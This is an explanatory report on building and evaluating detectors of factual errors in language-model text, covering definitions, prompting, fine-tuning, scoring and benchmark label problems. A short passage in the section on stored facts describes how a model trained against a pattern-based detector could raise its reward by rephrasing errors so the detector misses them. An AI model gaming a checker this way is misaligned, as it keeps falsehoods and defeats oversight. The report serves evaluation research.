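# Training Language Models to Detect Factual Errors in Text

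## What counts as a factual error and what a detector is asked to do

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Its output tends to read well whether or not it is true. Models misdate events, credit inventions to the wrong person and describe books that don't exist. Researchers usually call such output "hallucination". People cannot check everything models write, so developers also use another language model, or the same one in a second pass, to check it. A detector is a model that classifies a text as factually correct or incorrect, or marks where the errors are.

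Developers can get a detector by writing instructions for an existing model, by training a model further on text with errors in it, or by rewarding a model for correct verdicts. Each route needs a decision about what an error is, and one sentence is enough to show where the difficulties lie:

> Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911.

Both years are right. Changing 1911 to 1921 makes the sentence false, though it reads just as smoothly. This change is a planted error, which is an error that someone puts into correct text on purpose, so they know its place and type. Text with a planted error is called corrupted text. A natural error is one that a model or a person makes without being asked to.

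### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the document

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts. A faithfulness error is a statement that is not supported by a supplied text, called the grounding document, whether or not the statement is true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, but its faithfulness category also includes ignored instructions and answers that contradict themselves.

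The Curie sentence can fail either check without failing the other.

| Grounding document | Statement to check | Factuality error | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1911 for Chemistry | Chemistry prize in 1911 | No | No |
| Gives 1911 for Chemistry | Chemistry prize in 1921 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions only the Physics prize | Chemistry prize in 1911 | No | Yes |
| Misprints the Chemistry year as 1921 | Chemistry prize in 1921 | Yes | No |
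| Misprints the Chemistry year as 1921 | Chemistry prize in 1911 | No | Yes |

Machine-written summaries often contain true statements that the source text doesn't support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes one such summary, of a BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London. The summary correctly dates the election to 2016, although the year doesn't appear in the article. It also gets the candidate's name wrong.

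How much of this added material is true depends on the study. Trained readers checked summaries of 500 articles for Maynez and colleagues and found that over 90% of the additions were erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled the names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries from a single model. They found 441 that were unsupported but true, and 421 that were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The two studies counted different things and used different models. Cao and colleagues used a summariser with broad pretraining, which most of the earlier systems lacked, and Maynez and colleagues had already found that pretrained models make more true additions. A detector that treats every unsupported detail as false would have been wrong on about half of the unsupported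 details in the later summaries.

The last row of the table, a true statement that contradicts its document, is a common example in the literature. In *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model answers 1998. In *FaithBench* (2024), the passage describes water as having a smell, so "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination. The second-to-last row, a false statement that agrees with its document, gets less attention but is probably more dangerous. A faithfulness check that accepts 2001 as Google's founding year is working as intended, because the document contains that year.

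A faithfulness check needs the document and careful reading, while a factuality check needs a reference outside the model. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that such a reference can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. The correct answer can also change over time. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics, which is consistent with its training data but was wrong by December 2024.

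In practice, people often judge factuality by checking documents. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) define errors against world knowledge, which they take to be the web pages that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant. This shortcut is reasonable, but it can lead people to mistake an unsupported claim for a false one. If the search returns only a page about Curie's Physics prize, the 1911 claim lacks support but hasn't been shown to be false.

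### The forms a verdict can take

Given the corrupted Curie passage, a detector might return any of the following.

| Form of verdict | Output for the passage with 1921 |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole text | Contains an error |
| Label per claim | Physics prize in 1903: true. Chemistry prize in 1921: false |
| Marked span | "1921" |
| Error type | Wrong entity (a date) |
| Correction | 1921 becomes 1911 |
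| Uncertain | No judgement either way |

The least demanding task for a detector is to give one yes-or-no answer for the whole text, but that answer can be right for the wrong reason. A model that treats 1903, which is correct, as an error and accepts 1921, which is wrong, still correctly answers that the passage contains an error.

Labeling each claim separately rules that out. A claim is one checkable statement, often extracted from a longer text, and the way the text is split changes the share of claims that are true. The Curie passage can be split into two claims, that she won the Physics prize in 1903 and that she won the Chemistry prize in 1921, and the second is false. A finer split yields four claims: she won the Physics prize, she won it in 1903, she won the Chemistry prize, and she won it in 1921. Three quarters of the claims are then true instead of half, although the passage is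 the same. For this reason, *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how tests of hallucination detection differ, treats the splitting as part of the detection.

A span is the exact stretch of words marked as wrong. To mark one, the model has to tell the false part of a sentence from the true parts around it. People disagree about where spans begin and end. For example, "1921", "in 1921" and "in Chemistry in 1921" are all defensible. Belikova and Rykov studied a test set that includes several annotators' marks for the same text. In 22% of the pairs where two annotators differed, they had marked the same places but one had drawn wider boundaries. An advantage of spans is that they can be converted into a verdict on the whole text, whereas the label "contains an error" doesn't show where the error is.

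An error type requires a view of how the sentence went wrong. Mishra and colleagues use six types and illustrate most of them with the footballer Lionel Messi:

- a wrong entity, such as an incorrect birth date;
- a wrong relation, such as Messi acquiring the club PSG;
- a whole sentence that contradicts the evidence, such as a denial that he ever captained Argentina;
- an invention, such as his "famous airplane kick";
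- a subjective statement, such as that he is the best player in the world;
- an unverifiable one, such as that he sings to his family.

The type of error matters for repair, because a new word or phrase fixes a wrong entity, while an invented kick has to be deleted. The annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence had an error, but only 60.3% of the time on its exact type. Different projects also use different lists of error types. The Curie error would be a "numerical deviation" in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the HALUCHECK benchmark of corrupted texts.

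A correction requires the most knowledge. A model that has stored the fact that Frederick Soddy won the 1921 Chemistry prize could mark that year as wrong for Curie without knowing that the right one is 1911. The HALUCHECK prompt instructs the model to label the text true, false or uncertain, then copy each wrong span word for word, then give its correction. The model must leave the correction empty if it judges the detail to be entirely made up. One worked example in the prompt is similar to the Curie passage. Its text has Albert Einstein winning a Nobel Prize in 1925 for general relativity, and the correct output changes the year to 1921 and the reason to the photoelectric effect.

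"Uncertain" can refer to the model's knowledge or to the evidence in the documents, and the two are easily confused. In the HALUCHECK prompt, it refers to the limits of the model's knowledge, and the example is a prize awarded to an obscure regional novelist. To use the label well, a model needs some measure of those limits. On English passages about invented entities, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so 2% of the time. Fact-checking systems use "not enough evidence" to mean that the documents are insufficient to judge the claim. If the only document is a page that covers just the Physics prize, that is the right label for the 1911 claim, even if the model has the date stored.

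Models do not label claims consistently. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) follows one false claim, about a US politician and a hospice fraud, through several versions of a fact-checking system. Three versions had the same top three pieces of evidence, but one judged the claim refuted, another judged the evidence conflicting, and the third judged it insufficient.

### Prompting and training in plain terms

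After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Given the Curie passage and the question "Is this correct?", it might well continue with another question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow written instructions, called prompts, so it tends to answer. Such a model can work as a detector with only a prompt and no more training.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its verdict, either because it was prompted to or because it was trained to. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a passage that links Samsung's television service to the webOS operating system. With reasoning switched on, the model wrote that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen, then reached the correct verdict, which it had missed without reasoning.

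Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on inputs paired with desired outputs. For example, the corrupted Curie passage could be paired with "1921 is wrong; it should be 1911". Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the desired output more likely.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common alternative, uses less because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added numbers that modify their effect.

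A reward model assigns a score to an output. It usually learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, as Huang and colleagues describe. A reward model for factual accuracy should score the 1911 sentence above the 1921 sentence. Developers can use the scores to rank finished answers or to train another model.

In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces its own outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. This doesn't require anyone to write a perfect answer first. The reward can come from a reward model or from a simple rule, such as one point for marking "1921" as an error and none otherwise. Under such a rule, the reward depends only on the verdict, so a model that reaches the right verdict through a shortcut still gets the point.

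### Stored facts and familiar errors

Besides any evidence it receives, a detector can use facts stored in its weights, such as the year 1911, and patterns it has learned in how errors look. If whoever corrupted the training text usually changed the last year in a sentence, a detector trained on that text could mark "1921" without having learned anything about Curie. An error pattern is a regularity of this kind, either in how errors look or in how people label them. Chain of thought can make better use of stored facts and evidence, but it cannot supply a date that is in neither.

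A language model can often judge whether a claim is true using only the facts it has stored. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports how well the small model Phi-4-mini separates true claims from false ones, scored out of 100. It averaged 69.1 without retrieved text and 76.5 with it. Retrieval made little difference for claims about cities (96 without, 95 with), but it raised the score from 63 to 78 on a set of questions about little-known subjects, as expected if the model had stored the facts about cities but not the more obscure ones.

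The best-known evidence for error patterns comes from FEVER, a collection of 185,445 human-written claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on the claims alone, and these did nearly as well as the best systems given both claims and evidence. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset from the same line of work, reports that a claim-only classifier gets about 62% of FEVER labels right, against 33% for always guessing the most common label. Schuster and colleagues found strong cues in the wording of the claims, and models trained on FEVER did much worse on a test set without those cues, though stored facts could in principle explain some of the claim-only accuracy.

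It is hard to tell from a model's verdict whether the model relied on the evidence it was given. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, deleted the sentences that a model had cited for its verdict and asked again. A model that relied on the evidence should then answer "not enough information". The instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 44% of its accuracy after the first deletion. After ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER, it labelled 96% of claims correctly and lost only 11%. Fine-tuning had made it more accurate but much less dependent on the evidence.

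Deng and colleagues blame memorised knowledge, and their measurements of the model's internal states before fine-tuning give that explanation some support. The case is weaker for the fine-tuned model, because it was trained on the dataset whose wording gives away the labels. Deng and colleagues had also left out the claims labelled "not enough information", so its training included no examples of the answer they hoped it would give.

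The difference becomes important once people use the verdicts to oversee or train other models. Cao and colleagues used a detector to label the names, dates and numbers in a set of training summaries, then trained a summariser with a negative reward for each one labelled non-factual. They report that this made its summaries significantly more factual, so the method can work. But the detector's factuality verdicts were right only 91% of the time on their test data, and in this kind of training the wrong verdicts also affect the rewards.

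The source of those mistakes affects what the detector learns from them. If the detector relies on error patterns, a writing model trained against it can raise its reward by avoiding the pattern while keeping the falsehood, for instance by moving the wrong year to the front of the sentence. Further training of the writing model would then make the detector less useful, because the remaining errors would be the ones it misses. If used for oversight, the same detector would miss unfamiliar kinds of error and flag true sentences that resemble planted errors.

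A detector that relies on stored facts fails differently, on obscure subjects and recent events. Its gaps in knowledge are also likely to overlap with those of the model it checks, since the two have usually learned from similar text. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models and found that those that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese were also better at locating planted errors (a correlation of 0.83). They attribute this mainly to both tasks relying on remembered facts, though general ability could produce the same correlation. If their explanation is right, a model that wrongly dates Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1921 will probably accept that date when it checks its own work.

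## Choosing a test set, a score and a baseline

A detector that has learned only error patterns can score as well as one that has learned the facts if the test texts contain the same patterns. A detector's score also depends on how many of the texts contain an error and how reliable the labels are. Whether the score is impressive depends on which other systems the developers tried for comparison.

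### Precision, recall and the scores built from them

Suppose a detector gives a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 passages like the one about Curie, and half of them contain an error.

| | Passage has an error | Passage is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 400 true positives (TP) | 50 false positives (FP) |
| Detector passes it | 100 false negatives (FN) | 450 true negatives (TN) |

These four counts give all the usual scores.

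| Score | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 89% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 85% |

Precision is the share of flagged passages that are incorrect. Recall is the share of incorrect passages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of correct passages that it leaves unflagged. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Balanced accuracy gives correct and incorrect passages equal weight, however many there are of each.

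F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. Here the positives are errors, but *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) counts supported claims as positives, so its "true-positive rate" is the share of supported claims that a checker accepts. Swapping the classes changes F1 in the example from 0.84 to 0.86 but leaves balanced accuracy the same. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

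### Scoring a marked span

Span-F1 applies the F1 formula to characters. In the version that Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) use in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, G is the set of character positions that people labelled wrong, and P is the set that the detector marked:

> Precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|
>
> Recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|

The bars mean "number of characters in", and P ∩ G is the overlap. Suppose the labelled span in the corrupted Curie passage is "1921" and the detector marks "in 1921". It has marked seven characters, counting the space, and four of them are in the labelled span. Precision is 4/7, recall is 1, and F1 is 8/11, or 0.73.

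| Marked span | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1921" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "in 1921" | 4/7 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "in Chemistry in 1921" | 4/20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "1903" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three detectors all found the error. Their scores differ only because they put its boundary in different places, and people also disagree about where it belongs. The last detector marked a correct year, so it gets no credit, although it would in a yes-or-no test.

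Su and colleagues add up the characters over the whole dataset before dividing, which gives long spans more weight. An invented sentence of 200 characters counts as much as 50 wrong four-digit years. A correct passage with no marks adds nothing to the totals. Scoring it by itself would give zero divided by zero, so anyone who scores passages one at a time needs a rule for this case. When Su and colleagues use span-F1 as a reward in training, they give such a passage the full score of 1.

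### How the base rate changes a score

The base rate p is the share of test items that contain an error. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The table compares this detector with the one from the first example, which has 80% recall and 90% specificity.

| Base rate | F1 for flagging everything | F1 of the example detector | Precision of the example detector |
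|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 89% |
| 92% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 99% |

A program that flags everything as an error gets an F1 of 0.67 when the base rate of errors is 50%, and at 92% its F1 is higher than the example detector's. Its balanced accuracy is 50% at any base rate, which shows that it can't tell errors from correct text.

In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot false citations, four Qwen3 models flagged nearly every entry. The smallest flagged 95.9% and the 14-billion-parameter model flagged 98.5%, with a median stated confidence of 0.95. All four models had Matthews correlation coefficients close to zero, the value expected when verdicts are unrelated to the labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 got an F1 of 0.77 on the same test. The other reported figures imply that about 54% of the entries were false, so flagging every entry would have given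 an F1 of about 0.70.

Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of a detector's alarms are false. The example detector has a balanced accuracy of 85% at every base rate, but at a base rate of 5%, only about 30% of its alarms are right. Out of 1,000 passages, 50 contain an error, and the detector catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct passages, so 95 of its 135 alarms are false. To get half of its alarms right with the same recall, it would need a specificity of about 96%.

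A base rate of 5% is realistic. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), human annotators checked answers that models wrote from supplied web passages. They found errors in 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers and in 510 of Llama-2-7B's answers to the same questions. The same detector could be useful for checking the weaker model but produce mostly false alarms on the stronger one.

### Natural errors and errors made on request

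The most widely used test sets differ in where their errors come from. FRANK, RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact mainly contain natural errors that people found by reading, while HaluEval mostly contains errors that a model was asked to make.

FRANK contains 2,250 news summaries by models from 2015 to 2020. For *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), three annotators compared each sentence with the article and named the type of any error. The types include pronouns that refer to the wrong person and false links between events, such as putting them in the wrong order. This makes FRANK useful for finding which types of error a detector misses. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was right. For sentences that all three called wrong, agreement on the type was 74%. Despite the word "Factuality"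 in the paper's title, FRANK tests for what this report calls faithfulness errors, because the annotators took the article as the truth.

Its base rates are high, with errors in 92% of the one-sentence summaries from the XSum dataset and 43% of the longer ones from CNN/Daily Mail. One of its error types, grammar so bad that the sentence has no meaning, is rare in the output of current models.

RAGTruth is newer and larger, with 17,790 responses from six 2023 models. The models answered questions, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. Two annotators marked the spans that contained errors in each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error and 78.8% of the time on the spans. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model wrote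 that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. Both numbers are in the source, so a detector has to identify what each one refers to.

RAGTruth counts a true statement as an error if the source doesn't support it. Niu and colleagues gave such statements an extra label so that users can exclude them. The dataset is also large enough for training, and *LUMINA* (2025) lists 15,090 training responses and 2,700 test responses. The same six language models wrote the responses in both parts, so a detector trained on one part and tested on the other is not tested on text from a new model.

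LLM-AggreFact combines existing datasets of claims paired with documents. Tang and colleagues started with ten datasets and later added RAGTruth, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Models wrote most of the claims, nobody planted errors in them, and people labeled them. One dataset, WiCE, uses claims that people wrote for Wikipedia. The variety makes it harder for a detector to do well by learning patterns specific to one dataset. Splitting responses into sentences lowers the base rate of errors. In RAGTruth, 43% of whole responses contain an error, but only 8% of the RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact's test set are unsupported.

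Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built HaluEval by giving ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background, and asking for a plausible-sounding wrong answer. In their example, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers, each in a different way, then picked the more convincing one. This produced 30,000 errors across question answering, dialogue and summaries. At test time, a detector sees either the right or the wrong version, chosen at random.

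The method is cheap, and each text comes already labeled. But ChatGPT wrote the wrong versions, while the right ones came from existing datasets. The prompt for questions also allowed the wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one. A detector could therefore rely on length or ChatGPT's style instead of checking the facts. Niu and colleagues object more generally that artificial errors can differ substantially from natural ones.

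HaluEval also has 5,000 natural ChatGPT responses, and annotators found errors in 977 of them (19.5%). ChatGPT's usual error rate was probably lower, because Li and colleagues selected questions on which its answers varied most. They reported accuracy, which is a poor choice at this base rate because a detector that never flags anything would be right 80.46% of the time. The best model they tested scored 80.42%.

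| Test set | Items | Source of the errors | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 2,250 summaries | Summarisers from 2015 to 2020 | 92% (XSum), 43% (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses | Six models from 2023 | 43% |
| LLM-AggreFact (test set) | 29,320 claims | Mostly models, some Wikipedia text | 22% |
| HaluEval, made on request | 30,000 pairs | ChatGPT, asked for errors | About 50% |
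| HaluEval, natural | 5,000 responses | ChatGPT | 19.5% |

Natural errors are better evidence of how a detector will do in use, but only on text from models that make similar mistakes, and the models in these sets are now old. Errors made on request are good for controlled comparisons because they can cover any subject or error type in any number, but they can't establish how often a detector will be right about text that nobody altered. None of the three sets of mainly natural errors tests whether a detector can recognise a wrong date without a document to check it against.

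### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact's public leaderboard ranks systems by their average balanced accuracy across eleven datasets, with each dataset weighted equally. On 15 November 2026, the top five systems were all "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability and write no text.

| System | Company | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 |
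| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 |

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51 for a system their company sells, which combines the verdicts of three models. The gaps between the five leaders are too small to rank them. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives Jev a 95% confidence interval of 77.6 to 79.6, which contains all five scores.

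The equal weighting also gives a few claims a large effect on the overall score. One of the eleven datasets, AggreFact-CNN, has only 57 unsupported claims in the test set. Catching one more of them raises a system's overall score by 0.08 points, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore does unusually well on this dataset, scoring 76.5 against 67.6 for nimble-v4-max. On average over the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max leads by 80.6 to 79.8.

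Choosing a different score can reverse a ranking. Hobbs and Hinson published error rates for GauntletScore and for "Reader A", one of its three models. On the RAGTruth claims, those rates give the following results.

| System | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims kept | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 90.8% | 84.9% | 87.8% | 34% | 0.49 |
| Reader A alone | 78.9% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 48% | 0.59 |

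GauntletScore has higher balanced accuracy but lower F1, and two thirds of its alarms are false. It may still be the better choice if missing an error is much worse than checking a false alarm.

Two systems with nearly the same balanced accuracy can also make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, a difference well within the margin of error. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%. The averaging method affected the score more than the choice of model did. Pooling all the claims into one count raised Jev's score from 73.3% to 79.3%.

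Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found the same problem in an earlier pair, GPT-4 Turbo and the small checker MiniCheck-7B, whose average scores were 76.2% and 77.4%. On 5 of the 14 datasets they analyzed, fewer than half of the claims that at least one checker flagged were flagged by both. Developers looking for their model's mistakes would therefore have ended up with a different list depending on which checker they used. Both checkers also did poorly on unsupported claims whose words came mostly from the document, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers.

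The top score has risen by only about two points since then. Scores on ExpertQA, a dataset of experts' questions, have shown almost no progress. GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the current top five score between 59.0 and 60.6. The labels may be part of the reason.

### Test items with wrong or ambiguous labels

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined the labels in 14 benchmarks. Eleven are the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The other three are SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that need several documents) and CoverBench (which includes tables and financial data).

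Seo and colleagues first used a language model to remove statements that nobody could check out of context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This filter removed about 42% of the examples. They removed a further 3% that copied the document too closely. After balancing the two labels and removing duplicates, they had 1,749 items.

They looked for bad labels in three steps:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item. At least one of them disagreed with the human label on 40% of the items.
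2. GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning behind those verdicts for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. Only items that passed all three checks went forward, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers read each remaining item, at about four minutes apiece. They agreed on only 52.4% at first, so they reviewed many of the cases again.

Of the 344 items, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The models were clearly wrong on only the remaining 68. The mislabeled and ambiguous items made up about 16% of the full set of 1,749.

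Some ambiguities depended on background knowledge. In one, the document used "United" and the claim used "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. Others came from rounding, such as 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim. The largest group, 38%, came from documents that gave incomplete or indirect information.

Seo and colleagues made a cleaner test set, ClearFacts, by correcting the wrong labels and moving the ambiguous items to a separate set, GrayFacts. The corrections changed the ranking of models that were given instructions but no examples.

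| Model | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 on ClearFacts | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |

A small fine-tuned checker seemed to beat o1, a much larger reasoning model, on the original labels, but o1 led by four points after the labels were corrected.

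The method is biased, though, because the researchers only read items on which at least one of the four models disagreed with the label. If all four agreed with a wrong label, it stayed. The corrections therefore tend to favour models that reason like those four. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them.

The selection strongly affected the GrayFacts results. On this set, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, far worse than guessing, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5 and MiniCheck-7B got 30.9. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently, but a strong model can score this far below chance only because the items were ones on which similar models had disagreed with the labels.

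People confirmed each case, so the finding that some labels are wrong still holds. But Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the items and hadn't read all of them. Their corrections were also uneven. The number of unsupported items from AggreFact-CNN fell from 47 to 21, a reason to distrust small leads that depend on that dataset.

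### Few-shot prompts and ClearCheck

Few-shot prompting means putting some worked examples in the prompt. Tang and colleagues had compared their small checkers only with models that saw no examples, and the leaderboard does the same. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples, three for each of three labels, and gave them to all the language models. Scores on ClearFacts rose for all but one. The best model, o1, went from 85.4 to 88.7, and GPT-4o went from 83.3 to 87.3. With four other sets of examples, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4, so its improvement didn't depend on a lucky choice of examples.

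These gains affect how small checkers compare with larger models. On ClearFacts, GPT-4o led MiniCheck-7B by about two points without examples and by six with them. The larger models had their clearest advantage on claims that required combining several facts. On Hover, few-shot o1 scored 87.9 and MiniCheck-7B scored 76.8. On CoverBench, the scores were 78.5 and 60.0.

Large models are expensive to run on every sentence, so Seo and colleagues tried to match their performance with a small model called ClearCheck. They started with a Wikipedia page, had a language model extract a fact and write a question about it, then found the answer on another page. For example, a page about computers might include the fact that computers execute programs, which leads to the question of what a program is. They repeated this to build a chain of facts, and the model wrote a claim that depended on all of them.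 To make unsupported claims, they removed some of the documents or changed a detail in the claim.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 25,200 of these examples, together with 57,000 from ANLI, an existing dataset of sentence pairs. For each example, Llama 3.1 405B supplied a direct answer and an answer with a chain of thought, and the small model learned to produce both.

| Training | Answers directly | Reasons first |
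|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| ANLI and multi-hop claims (ClearCheck) | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| ANLI and multi-hop claims, direct answers only | 80.9 | Not tested |

Adding the new claims raised the score by 2.7 points when the model answered directly. The relative gain was 12.8% on CoverBench and 7.1% on Hover, but only 0.4% on the LLM-AggreFact datasets. Like the new claims, Hover's claims come from Wikipedia and depend on several pages, so some of its gain could come from practice on similar text. This explanation fits CoverBench less well, because its tables and financial data resemble the training text less.

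The last row of the table tells us more about the role of reasoning. Training on the new claims brought no gain when the data left out chains of thought. But after the model had trained on chains of thought, writing out its reasoning before the verdict did not change its score. The chains of thought seem to have helped as training material, perhaps because they show which facts a verdict depends on. The differences are small and each comes from a single comparison, so this result is only suggestive.

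### What a fair comparison must contain

ClearCheck's apparent gain depends on the baseline. It scores 16.6 points higher than the original Llama 3.1 8B with no examples in the prompt, 9.9 points higher than the same model with nine examples, and 2.7 points higher than the version trained only on ANLI. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the new claims. Reporting only the first would make them look about six times as useful.

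A fair comparison therefore needs the same model before training, with a good prompt, and a version trained on the same amount of ordinary data. It also needs:

- **A strong current model with examples and room to reason.** This is still often missing. Do Rosario and Atef's prompt told GPT-6 Astra not to write out its reasoning, and they acknowledge that they never tested a prompt that invites it.
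- **Trivial detectors.** One should flag everything and another nothing. If the test supplies documents, a third should see only the claims, as the claim-only classifiers for FEVER did.
- **Recall and specificity for each dataset.** Readers can then work out the precision at their own base rate. For marked spans, the paper should also state how it counts overlap and passages with no error.
- **Settings chosen on separate data.** Do Rosario and Atef built a system that passed Jev's less confident verdicts to Astra. It scored 75.8% when they chose the confidence threshold on the test claims themselves, and 74.1% when they chose it on other claims.
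- **Confidence intervals for the differences,** with every system tested on the same items.
- **A check of the labels by people.** The sample should include items on which the models and the labels agree, because Seo and colleagues' method could not find mistakes there.
- **Errors from a source that played no part in training.** A detector trained on planted errors needs a separate score on natural ones, such as mistakes that newspapers have corrected. A high score on planted errors alone, for instance on the HALUCHECK benchmark, is not enough.

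## Prompting an instruction-tuned model to find errors

Developers can try a prompted detector in minutes, but the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The prompt determines what counts as an error, whether the model has a document to check against, and what form the answer takes.

### A complete prompt for the Curie passage

This example prompt asks for a factuality check of the corrupted passage, without a document:

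```
Task: Check each factual claim in the passage.

Definition: A claim is false if it conflicts with the facts of the
world. Ignore style, and ignore facts that the passage leaves out.

Document: None. Use what you know.

Examples:
Albert Einstein was born in 1889. | false | "1889" | 1879
Ada Lovelace was born in 1815. | true
The village poet Edda Marlin was born in 1874. | uncertain

Format: Write one line per claim: the claim, then true, false or
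uncertain. If it is false, copy the wrong words exactly and then
give the correction. If you do not know, write "uncertain".

Passage: Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in
Chemistry in 1921.
```

A correct answer has two lines. The first labels the Physics claim true, and the second labels the Chemistry claim false, marks "1921" as the error and corrects it to 1911. Changing any one part of the prompt can change that answer.

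| Change to the prompt | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| The task becomes "Find the error in this passage" | The model marks a year even in the correct passage, because the wording implies that there is an error |
| The definition becomes "not supported by the document", and the document covers only the Physics prize | The model rejects the Chemistry claim with either year |
| The document misprints the Chemistry year as 1921 | The model accepts 1921 |
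| Every example contains a wrong year | The model marks 1903 as well |
| The format becomes yes or no for the whole passage | The model gets credit for "contains an error" even if it took 1903 to be the error |
| "Uncertain" is no longer an option | A model that hasn't stored the date has to guess |

A prompt can easily describe a different task from the one intended. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) set out to compare the factual accuracy of summaries, but its prompt asked GPT-4o-mini which of two summaries better covered the article's most important points. The model tended to reject both as not informative enough, and the paper then added an instruction to pick the more faithful summary if neither was good. Another of its prompts defines an "intrinsic error" as misinformation "that is present in the original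 text", although the term usually means a statement that contradicts the source. A model that followed the written definition would look for summaries that repeat the source's own mistakes.

Including worked examples in the prompt usually helps, as Seo and colleagues found when they used nine, so a strong model prompted with examples is the right baseline for a trained detector.

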